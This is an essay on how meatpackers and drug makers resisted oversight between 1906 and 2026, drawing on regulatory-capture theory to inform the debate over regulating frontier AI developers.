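# How Regulated Industries Resisted Accountability, and What It Implies for Advanced AI

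## What accountability means here, and how an industry can resist it

Companies whose products can harm the public have long opposed outside oversight. Meatpackers, drug makers, banks and cigarette companies have all done so, and most of them came under some form of oversight anyway. This history is newly relevant because legislators are debating rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Members of the 118th US Congress (2023–2024) proposed more than 150 bills on AI, according to a count cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). How well the history applies to AI depends on what the companies did, when they did it, and whether their objections were sound.

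### The parts of an accountability regime

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the word's use in political talk, where it is mostly a term of praise. Applied to companies, an accountability regime is a set of rules that lets someone outside a company learn what it does, judge it against a standard and impose consequences.

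Suppose a company makes pressure cookers, and the law requires the lid to stay locked at twice the normal working pressure. The company must send its test results to a safety office, which decides whether the cookers pass and can halt sales if they fail. Without the standard, the office might know that four lids in a thousand came loose but not whether that was too many. Without the reporting duty, it would learn of a faulty lid only after someone was burned. If the company's own engineers decided what passes, borderline lids would tend to pass. If the office could not halt sales, the company could ignore its warnings.

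That last case is less clear-cut, because a published letter may lose the company customers. Bovens counts such informal effects as consequences, and he thinks the possibility of a sanction, more than its use, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. For the same reason, he does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. Published data may go unread if no one has the job of examining them.

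Existing arrangements divide these parts differently. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, so the consequence (no sales) applies from the start. In a third-party audit, a body other than the company or the regulator examines the company and supplies information and an opinion, but someone else has to act on them. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees carry out official safety checks. In self-regulation, an industry writes standards and enforces them on its own members, so the judge is outside the company but still within the industry.

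### Where a company can resist

Industry resistance is action by regulated companies to prevent, weaken, delay or undo an accountability regime. The term does not imply that the companies are right or wrong. A company that loses at one stage can usually try again at the next.

Before anyone has drafted a bill, companies try to keep the subject off the agenda. They dispute that their product does harm, pay for research and publicity, and offer voluntary standards in place of law. They may also try to influence how officials think about the industry, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses as "cultural capture". A focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda, can undo years of this work.

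Once a bill exists, lobbyists and campaign donors push for exemptions, low penalties, late starting dates, and a small budget for the regulator. They may also seek preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company facing fifty different state laws has a legitimate reason to want a single one, but preemption also removes any state laws stricter than the national one. Agencies can sometimes preempt state laws without a new statute. Carpenter and Moss cite two federal banking regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

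A statute may require "adequate testing" without defining "adequate". After the law passes, an agency writes the detailed binding rules in a process called rulemaking. Companies take part by submitting data, cost estimates and objections, by asking for further study, and by threatening to sue. Few members of the public are still watching by then. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, recounts how the political scientist Marver Bernstein described the pattern in 1955: regulatory laws come out of short bursts of agitation, attention fades, and the agency is left to deal with the industry alone. Procedure adds to the delay, which helps a company that only wants time. Dickinson complains that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies avoid it, and treats this as a reason not to write technology-specific law at all.

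Companies ask courts to strike down or narrow a rule, typically arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step. Litigation can also hurt companies, because discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can be forced to hand over internal documents, may reveal what a company knew about its product. Companies limit the damage by settling early, claiming that documents are confidential between lawyer and client, or asking the judge to seal them.

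Companies can resist enforcement in quieter ways. A company can contest each finding, press legislators to cut the inspectors' budget, or hire the inspectors away (the "revolving door"). Some can choose their regulator. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that pick a market or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator.

Once a law is established, companies may seek its repeal or find that they can live with it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. He wrote that the courts had already limited the Commission's functions, that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Writers on regulation often cite the letter, but Carpenter and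 Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of what the Commission later did.

### Who wins, and how anyone would know

The usual explanation of how a few companies can prevail over millions of people goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* illustrates it with an air-pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each, or $80 million in all, and is worth about $10 to each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 billion. The benefit is more than forty times the cost. But each company can save $8 million by defeating the rule, while nobody will spend a week lobbying in Washington for $10. People who stay home also receive the $10 if others win, which economists call the free-rider problem.

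Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, went further, concluding that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates "primarily for [their] benefit". The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and the industry gives the political party votes and money in return. Stigler's main test used state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads in the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good, and he found all three patterns. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks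 that served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 for those that served only one. Stigler conceded that a second test, on the dates at which states began to license occupations, gave weaker results.

If Stigler's rule is taken literally, industries have little to resist. He acknowledged that some regulation was "onerous", such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but considered it exceptional. Historians had made similar claims before him. Gabriel Kolko, for example, interpreted the meat inspection law of 1906 as benefiting the big packers.

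The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought this picture was too uniform, and sorted policies by who pays and who gains. When a small group gains and everyone pays a little, the small group usually gets its way. Wilson called this "client politics", and Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives river and harbour works as an example. When a small group pays and everyone gains a little, as when a legislature closes a tax loophole, he called it "entrepreneurial politics". Small groups fight each other when both costs and benefits fall on them, and majorities decide when both are spread widely. Most safety rules for an industry are entrepreneurial. They pass when someone gets an inattentive public to notice, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did by labelling legislators' votes as for or against the consumer.

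Environmental law is a hard case for Olson's theory, as Melnick discusses at length. Clean air is worth a little to everyone and costs a few companies a great deal, so Olson's reasoning predicts that it would have hardly any organised defenders. Yet several environmental groups founded around 1970 prospered, and Congress passed statutes that set strict deadlines and gave citizens a right to sue, partly because reformers had read the theories of capture and wanted to guard against it. Some companies did profit from environmental rules, but that does not show that they brought the rules about. American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, endorsed the treaty restricting the chemicals once they saw that it would raise their earnings, but they joined late, and Congress later taxed the windfall away.

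Carpenter and Moss base their standard of proof on this distinction. They define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated shifting of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. They say anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, nor is showing that it benefited, since every regulation benefits somebody. They consider proof of the industry's role elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. They accept that so strict a test will miss some real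 capture, but think false alarms are the more common error.

They draw two further distinctions that matter for the industries that follow. Capture is "weak" if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and "strong" if the public would be better off abolishing or entirely replacing it. Capture can also be "corrosive", weakening rules and enforcement that cost companies money, whereas Stigler had in mind rules that keep out competitors. Much of what companies do at the stages described above would be corrosive capture if it succeeded and harmed the public. Resistance is much easier to document than capture, because letters, lawsuits and lobbying leave records whether or not they work.

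### The arguments against reform, and when they are good ones

Opponents of a rule also need reasons they can give in public. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three that have recurred since the French Revolution. Perversity is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to fix, futility is the claim that it will change nothing, and jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something valuable already achieved. The pressure-cooker company might say that the rule will raise prices and so keep old, dangerous cookers in use, that careless cooks cause the accidents regardless of the lid, or that the rule will ruin the small firms that invent better lids.

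Any of these could be true. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that evidence sometimes supports such claims, but that they are often speculation. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to take the claims seriously because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He recalled a memorandum listing every way a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages might backfire, from off-the-books work to false identities. The long list didn't indicate how likely any of them was. He added that reformers also make bad arguments, and he thought the easiest to give up was the claim that disaster will follow unless their reforms are adopted.

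Some regulation has been wasteful or harmful. Under the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, environmentalists and eastern coal producers together obtained a requirement for smokestack scrubbers. According to a study Melnick cites, this requirement was worse for both the economy and the air than obvious alternatives. Useful rules can also have side effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's arguments that large firms bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and that the bank reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

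Dickinson argues generally for restraint in regulating new technology. He says regulators cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good detailed rules require, early rules may lock in early designs, and the largest companies are best placed to shape the rules. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud. General law also provides accountability, through a standard, discovery, a judge and damages. But it mostly operates after the harm, and only if the injured can trace that harm to the company.

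The point about knowledge is the hardest to settle. A company usually understands its product better than the officials who want to regulate it, so its warnings deserve a hearing, but for the same reason outsiders have trouble checking them. A warning backed by data that outsiders can inspect is worth more than one that rests on the company's word, and some warnings can later be compared with what happened.

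### The choice of cases

Most of the cases in the following sections are American, because the record of hearings, lawsuits and internal papers is fullest in the United States, and nearly all are famous. Case studies of regulation have often been chosen loosely. In 1980, for example, Wilson edited a volume on nine regulatory programmes, partly to test the theory of capture. DeLong notes in *Models of Regulation* that Wilson acknowledged having no particular system for choosing the agencies.

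Choosing famous cases biases the sample, though. An industry's resistance tends to become famous when it fails, after a disaster or lawsuit has made its files public. A bill that died in committee leaves few records, and Melnick observes that attempts to assemble a majority for major environmental laws fail far more often than they succeed. Famous cases will therefore make resistance look less effective than it is, and disaster look like a more dependable cause of reform than it is. They probably also make companies look wrong more often than they were, since few people write about needless rules that an industry rightly stopped.

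The American setting introduces a different bias. Carpenter and Moss list the filibuster, the two chambers of Congress, the presidential veto and the law on administrative procedure among the obstacles to changing American policy. These obstacles give a company many places to stop a new rule, but they also make a rule harder to remove once it is in force.

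## Food: meat inspection in 1906 and bacterial testing in the 1990s

Federal inspectors have examined meat in American slaughterhouses since 1891, and meat companies have disputed how far the inspection should go for nearly as long. They fought over visible filth in packing plants in 1906 and over bacteria in the 1990s. Both times the companies argued that cooking makes meat safe, and by the 1990s the law depended on that claim.

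### The Beveridge amendment and the Wadsworth substitute

By the 1880s a few Chicago firms, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, were shipping meat across the country and to Europe. Critics called them the Beef Trust. Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881 for fear of disease, and meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). The packers were wary of federal inspection at first because asking for it might look like admitting that their meat was unsafe, but they later wanted a government stamp to reopen these markets. The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 gave them one at public expense. Inspectors checked animals before and after slaughter, but the law required this only for exports. Inspectors also did not follow the meat into the rooms where workers made sausages and canned goods.

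In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales dropped. President Theodore Roosevelt sent Charles Neill, the commissioner of labor, and James Reynolds, a social reformer, to inspect the plants. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), described workers shovelling meat off dirty wooden floors and handling it with unwashed hands. Neill and Reynolds saw a freshly killed hog slide part way into a privy, and two men then hung it up with the other carcasses without cleaning it. Floor superintendents told them that cooking would sterilise the meat, but much of it went into smoked products and sausages that people ate uncooked. Labels on the cans stated that the government had inspected the contents, but no inspector had seen them.

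Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana wrote a bill that extended inspection to every stage of preparation and let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules. The Senate passed it in May as an amendment to the department's annual funding bill. In the House, it went to the Agriculture Committee, controlled by James Wadsworth, a New York rancher, and William Lorimer of Chicago. They worked with managers from Swift and Morris on a substitute that kept the wider inspection but changed the clauses that made it strict.

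Beveridge's proposal would have charged the packers a fee for every animal slaughtered. In the message that accompanied Reynolds and Neill's report, Roosevelt put the fee at no more than 8 cents a head. He wrote that he would have preferred the government to pay, but that Congress could then defeat the law by voting too little money, which would be easy once the public lost interest. The Department of Agriculture already lacked the money to put inspectors in every plant that wanted them. Wadsworth's substitute put the cost back on taxpayers. Thomas Wilson, the Morris manager who spoke for the packers at the committee's hearings, said they would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them".

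The Beveridge bill also required a date on each can. Reynolds and Neill had found mouldy canned meat that the company admitted was several years old. A superintendent said it would be turned into grease, but the two men pointed out that no law stopped the company from mixing it with other meat and selling it under the inspection label. The packers objected that shoppers would refuse sound meat just because the can was old, and Wadsworth left the dates out.

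His third change let packers challenge the department's decisions in federal court. A company that loses a carcass to an inspector's mistake has a fair claim to some kind of appeal, but an inspector who may have to defend any condemnation before a judge has a reason to condemn less. Roosevelt wrote to Wadsworth on 15 June 1906 that the clause showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration". In the same letter he withdrew his complaint that the substitute gave inspectors no right to enter a plant at any hour. It did contain such a provision, though he thought it weaker than Beveridge's.

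### The unpublished report as a threat

Roosevelt had Reynolds and Neill's report before Congress did, and he used it to bargain. On 26 May, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* (1906), he offered to keep the report private in exchange for effective inspection, because he feared that publication would hurt the trade. Five days later he wrote that every change Wadsworth proposed was for the worse, that together they were ruinous, and that he now had to release the report. He sent it to Congress on 4 June.

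A threat like this no longer works once it is carried out, but Roosevelt had another. In his message to Congress, he warned that without inspection at all stages, he would order the government's labels removed from canned meat. The packers had wanted those labels since the 1880s.

Lorimer and Wadsworth responded by forcing the release of another report, from the Bureau of Animal Industry, which ran the inspections for the Department of Agriculture. It accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". Newman, an economist and a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, prefers the bureau's version, and argues that Reynolds and Neill knew nothing of meatpacking and told the president what he wanted to hear. Their inexperience is a fair criticism, but by their own account they rejected most of the affidavits people offered them and reported only what they had checked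 in person, so their findings do not depend on whether Sinclair was right. The bureau was reporting on plants where its own inspectors worked. Reynolds and Neill described conditions in the plants but did not try to measure how many people the meat had made ill.

In June the House committee gave up the court-review clause, and Roosevelt stopped insisting on the fee and the dates. The Senate held out for both and then yielded. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which Roosevelt signed on the same day as the Food and Drugs Act, therefore did not require dates on cans and left taxpayers to pay for inspection. It made inspection compulsory for meat sold across state lines as well as abroad, extended it to prepared products, and gave the department power over sanitation. A permanent appropriation of $3 million a year partly addressed Roosevelt's worry that a later Congress would cut the inspectors'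 funding.

### Did the large packers want inspection?

In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko called the big packers "warm friends of regulation", especially regulation that fell mostly on their small competitors. Some evidence supports this. The packers had welcomed the 1891 law. At the 1906 hearings, Wilson complained that small firms without inspectors never lost money on condemned animals, and he asked Congress to end this advantage. After the Act passed, Armour boasted that nobody would support it more heartily.

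The order of events is evidence against Kolko's account, though. In 1884 Nelson Morris and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange lobbied against creating the Bureau of Animal Industry. In a 1992 article on the origins of the 1891 law, the economist Gary Libecap argued that the packers accepted inspection to defend themselves against local butchers, who were losing business to refrigerated Chicago beef and claimed it was diseased. Newman similarly argues that in 1906 reformers wrote a bill that threatened the packers, who then turned it into one they could profit from. He finds no point at which the packers lobbied for a government-enforced cartel. The law that Armour praised in July did not include the fee, so the praise is weak evidence of what Armour had wanted in May.

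Newman still agrees with Kolko that the large packers gained. The department did not have enough inspectors for every firm, and those too small to justify one had to stop selling across state lines. A fee on each animal might have eased this shortage, so the large packers' success in avoiding the fee may also have hurt their smaller rivals. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6 per cent of its net worth to more than 9. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919.

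These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Meat sales were unusually poor in 1906, so any later year looks good by comparison, and the First World War brought the packers enormous orders from 1914. Newman also says the number of plants the department inspected rose over this period, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep fall in the number of packers. By 1929 the big packers' share was back to 58 per cent.

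Under Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, the packers deliberately moved the bill towards their own interest on the fee and the dates. But the Act of 1906 served the public interest much better than the law it replaced, and Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat. The record is better described as partly successful resistance than as capture.

### E. coli and the question of cooking

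For most of the century after 1906, inspectors judged carcasses by sight, touch and smell, none of which detects bacteria. The 1906 Act and its successors forbid the sale of "adulterated" meat. Under one definition, meat is adulterated if it contains a harmful substance, but if nobody added the substance, the amount must be enough to ordinarily make the meat injurious to health.

The American Public Health Association tested this wording when it sued to make the government put warnings on raw meat, and lost in 1974. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that ordinary cooking kills Salmonella and that "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid". A plant could therefore sell raw meat with Salmonella on it under a stamp reading "inspected and passed".

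In January 1993 hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants infected about 700 people in the western United States with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can destroy the kidneys. Four children died. The restaurants had not cooked the meat hot enough to kill the bacterium, so under the old reasoning the cook would have been to blame. But in September 1994 Michael Taylor, the new head of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), announced that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing the strain as adulterated. FSIS, which now inspects meat for the Department of Agriculture, made this change without a new statute or rulemaking. It also planned to test about 5,000 samples from plants and shops.

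In *Texas Food Industry Association v. Espy*, a suit in a Texas federal court, meat and grocery trade associations argued that FSIS had acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers and skipped the public comment required for a new rule. In December 1994 the judge refused to stop the testing. He accepted that thorough cooking kills the strain, but said that many Americans consider a rare or medium hamburger properly cooked, and the bacterium can survive in one. He therefore found the contaminated meat injurious to health as people ordinarily ate it. He also held that FSIS did not need public comment because it had only interpreted an existing law.

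The industry had lost on a factual question about how people eat hamburgers. Nobody had shown anything similar about Salmonella, so selling meat contaminated with it remained legal.

### HACCP and *Supreme Beef*

Testing for one strain did not change how plants worked. In 1996 FSIS issued a rule that required every meat and poultry plant to plan and record its own safety controls, a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). LSU Law's *Can the DOA use HACCP to Inspect Meet Processors* explains that a plant finds the steps where it can control a hazard, sets limits for them, such as a temperature or acidity level, then monitors those limits and corrects any deviation. The company does most of the checking, and the inspector examines the company's system and records.

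To find out whether the plans worked, FSIS tested finished products for Salmonella. For ground beef, it set the standard at 7.5 per cent of samples testing positive, its estimate of the national average. It took 53 samples in each round, and a plant failed if more than five were positive. If the samples are independent, a plant with a true rate of exactly 7.5 per cent would pass about four rounds in five and have less than a 1 per cent chance of failing three in a row. After a third failure, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant without inspectors cannot legally sell meat.

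Supreme Beef, a Texas ground-beef producer, failed its first round of tests in 1998–99, with 47 per cent of samples positive. It failed the second with 20.8 per cent positive, although its own parallel tests had found 7.5 per cent. It was failing the third when FSIS moved to suspend inspections at its plant in October 1999. The company sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. A district judge ruled in its favour, and the government appealed.

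Since Salmonella alone did not make meat adulterated, the government relied on another definition in the Act, which covers meat prepared "under insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. It argued that high Salmonella counts are a sign that a plant lacks proper controls. Supreme Beef replied that its plant was clean and that the trimmings it bought had more Salmonella on them than other cuts. The government did not dispute this, but said that a company that grinds meat has to match its controls to the meat it buys.

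Writing for the federal appeals court in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), Judge Patrick Higginbotham rejected the government's case. He reasoned that meat a plant has "rendered" injurious must have changed for the worse inside the plant. The Food Safety and Inspection Service tested only the finished beef, not the incoming meat, so a spotless plant with bad suppliers could fail. He concluded that the standard in effect regulated what the company bought, which the Federal Meat Inspection Act gave the department no power to do.

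The government also argued that grinding spreads Salmonella from infected meat to clean meat, which does happen inside the plant. Higginbotham held that because Salmonella does not, under the law, make meat injurious to health, spreading it does not either.

The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001) attributed the ruling entirely to Salmonella's legal status. Higginbotham wrote that the standard did not fail for that reason. But Salmonella's status explains why the government had to argue about the plant. The government could condemn beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 regardless of where the bacteria had come from.

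Higginbotham's ruling struck down a limit on the finished meat, but it might have allowed a rule that prescribed a treatment inside the grinding plant. In 1977 another appeals court had accepted that identical wording in the food and drug law let the Food and Drug Administration make fish smokers heat their fish enough to prevent botulism, even though the spores arrived with the fish. That court refused to enforce the particular rule because of faults in the rulemaking, but Higginbotham saw no conflict between his ruling and its view of the agency's power.

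Supreme Beef went bankrupt during the appeal, which could have ended the case. The National Meat Association, a trade group, joined the case so that the ruling would stand whatever happened to the company. FSIS kept testing, and Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reported that any plant failing two rounds would get an in-depth review. Agriculture Secretary Ann Veneman said the department could still close plants that broke other requirements. The Salmonella standard remained, but the department could no longer close a plant for exceeding it, which had been the main penalty.

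### Changes in contamination and illness

The evidence on whether these measures made people safer is mixed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that campaigns for such rules, claims that *E. coli* illness fell by more than 40 per cent in the decade after the 1994 decision. ConsumerAffairs' *USDA withdraws proposed rule limiting Salmonella in raw poultry food* repeats the figure. But the group only compares illness before and after the decision. HACCP began in the same decade and restaurants became more careful with hamburgers, so the 1994 decision cannot account for all of the decline.

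The evidence from poultry is less favorable to testing. FSIS told its scientific advisers in *2021-2023 National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria For Foods (NACMCF)* that the share of poultry carrying Salmonella had dropped significantly over 25 years, but with "no meaningful reduction" in the human infections attributed to poultry. Consumer Reports, which also campaigns on the subject, puts Salmonella infections from all sources at about 1.35 million a year in the United States and attributes nearly a fifth of them to chicken and turkey. These figures are estimates because most people who fall ill never learn which meal was responsible.

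One likely reason for the mismatch is that the existing standards count every sample with any Salmonella. A chicken with a few cells of a mild strain counts the same as one heavily contaminated with a dangerous strain. A plant can therefore lower its count by cleaning up lightly contaminated birds, which cause few illnesses.

### The poultry proposals, 2024 to 2026

FSIS tried to correct this in 2024, using the method that had worked for *E. coli*. It began with frozen stuffed chicken whose breading is browned in the factory, so that the raw product looks cooked. *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) declared such products adulterated if they contained at least one colony-forming unit of *Salmonella* (roughly, one living bacterium) per gram. As with rare hamburgers, the argument was that people could not be relied on to cook the food thoroughly.

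In August FSIS proposed to extend the approach to raw chicken carcasses and parts, and to ground chicken and turkey. Poultry would have exceeded the limits if it contained any of the most virulent strains of Salmonella and its total Salmonella reached a threshold, which CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives as 10 units per gram. Plants would also have had to send their own test results to FSIS electronically. The proposal would have made poultry over the limits illegal to sell, so the government would not have had to show that a plant was dirty, as it had failed to do in *Supreme Beef*. FSIS had also considered a limit for live birds arriving at the plant, but dropped the idea because the research did not support one and small producers said it would overwhelm them.

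FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025, three months after a change of administration. It had received 7,089 comments, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). Most came from letter-writing campaigns, and 1,415 were unique. Commenters had disputed the agency's legal authority, the science behind the limits and the cost to small firms. FSIS wrote that they had raised "several important issues that warrant further consideration", but did not say which issues led it to withdraw the proposal.

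The Meat Institute, a trade group, had urged President Trump to drop the proposal, according to IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026). The National Chicken Council praised the withdrawal, saying the rule would have raised costs with no meaningful benefit to health. The Department of Agriculture gave similar reasons, citing "significant financial and operational burdens". The industry's request may not have caused the withdrawal, since the new administration was hostile to regulation in general.

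The agency's own record gives some support to the industry's point about health benefits, because contamination fell for a quarter-century with no clear fall in illness. But the 2024 limits responded to that failure by targeting heavily contaminated birds and dangerous strains, which earlier standards had not singled out. No plant ever had to meet the limits, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

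FSIS has not withdrawn the narrower rule on stuffed chicken, but it is not testing products to enforce it. The agency first moved the start of testing from May to November 2025, then postponed it indefinitely. It explained in *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* that the available tests gave false positives, especially at low levels of contamination. This is a real problem for a limit as low as one bacterium per gram, since a false positive could force a company to recall safe food.

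On 14 January 2026 the agency held a public meeting to begin work on replacing its withdrawn poultry proposal. Henderson (2026), in *Support for USDA-FSIS' Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry*, reported that some speakers still favoured the old one. Consumer Reports asked the agency to start the stuffed-chicken tests and apply the same standard to other poultry.

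## Medicines: proof of safety, proof of effect and trial results

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let drug makers, unlike meatpackers, sell their products without anyone's permission. Officials who objected to a medicine had to prove in court that it broke the law. Congress later moved the burden of proof to manufacturers. From 1938 they had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would copy this arrangement.

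### The 1906 Act and its gaps

Members of Congress had been introducing food and drug bills since 1879. *Part I*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts nearly 100 of them, while EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* (2021) counts about 160. Whiskey distillers and food processors organised against the bill that finally passed, as did the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of patent medicines, the branded remedies sold directly to the public. In a statement quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*, the association asked why the government, if it could judge drugs by their therapeutic value, should not also ban misleading books of theology.

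The Senate passed the bill in February 1906 by 63 votes to 4, but the Speaker, Joseph Cannon, kept it off the House calendar. By March it seemed to have failed. The patent-medicine makers lost partly because the outcry over a scandal in another industry, meat, then forced Cannon to allow a vote. The House approved the bill by 241 to 17.

The Act mainly regulated labels. A label could not be false or misleading, and it had to state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. A company could still sell a morphine syrup to quiet babies if the label gave the dose, as the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* points out.

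In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the next year, but under the new wording prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to defraud. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the law's replacement, described the results. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes, won an acquittal. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims off the label of another product, which had started as a horse liniment.

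### Why reform stalled from 1933

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had a small group write a new food and drug law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers calls himself a biased judge of what followed, but he admits that the group made mistakes. The group asked the food and drug trades for their opinions without showing them a draft, and he came to think that this had caused lasting suspicion.

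The bill banned misleading labels and advertisements whether or not anyone could prove fraud. It also required makers of proprietary drugs to print their formulas and to disclose when a drug relieved a disease but did not cure it. The head of the Proprietary Association told a Senate committee that it was "very doubtful" whether the packaged-medicine business could continue, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about proposed laws. Other opponents said the bill would end Americans' right to treat themselves. One magazine writer suggested that people might need a prescription for aspirin, but conceded that the bill did not say so.

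Magazines had campaigned for the 1906 law, but now most of the press was silent or hostile. Cavers attributed this to the threat to advertising revenue. The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 Quotes* reproduces one appeal to publishers that warned them of the income they would lose and urged them to put personal pressure on their senators. In five years, the New York Times put the bill on its front page only once, when it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Franklin Roosevelt supported the bill but gave other laws priority.

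Cavers thought the companies were trying to get a law that would satisfy the public without changing much, rather than to defeat every bill. Their sales depended on goodwill, and defeating every bill might have persuaded customers that the trade could not withstand regulation.

One of their main targets was the FDA's practice of seizing a dangerous or fraudulent product in many places at once. A company that believed its product was lawful then had to defend it in several distant courts. In 1935 Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, the home state of the Vick Chemical Company, won a vote of 44 to 29 to allow only one seizure for misbranding unless the product was "imminently dangerous to health". That limit would have protected Banbar because horsetail is harmless in itself, even though a diabetic who took it instead of insulin could die.

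The patent-medicine makers also wanted to leave the regulation of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could do little more than order a company to stop making a false claim. The commission lobbied hard to keep this role. The bill failed in 1936 because of this dispute, which Congress settled in the FTC's favour in March 1938. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, opposed the bill longest. They wanted courts to have more power to overturn the Department of Agriculture's rules, much as the meatpackers had in 1906.

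### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections, as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically similar to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

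No law required such tests, and selling a toxic drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because it was misbranded, since the word "elixir" implies a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they found all but about six of the 240 gallons.

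The owner, Samuel Massengill, said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part", but he pleaded guilty. The official record of one case, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, gives a fine of $9,300. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the fine at $26,000, the most the law allowed. The company also paid more than half a million dollars in claims, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, so the claims cost it about twenty times as much as the larger fine.

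The deaths sped up the bill and also changed it. Cavers thought the earlier versions would probably not have prevented the disaster, because they let the FDA act against a dangerous drug only once it was on sale. His group had been told to keep to that approach, and he doubted Congress would have accepted a licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a requirement for review before sale, and the Senate passed it without debate.

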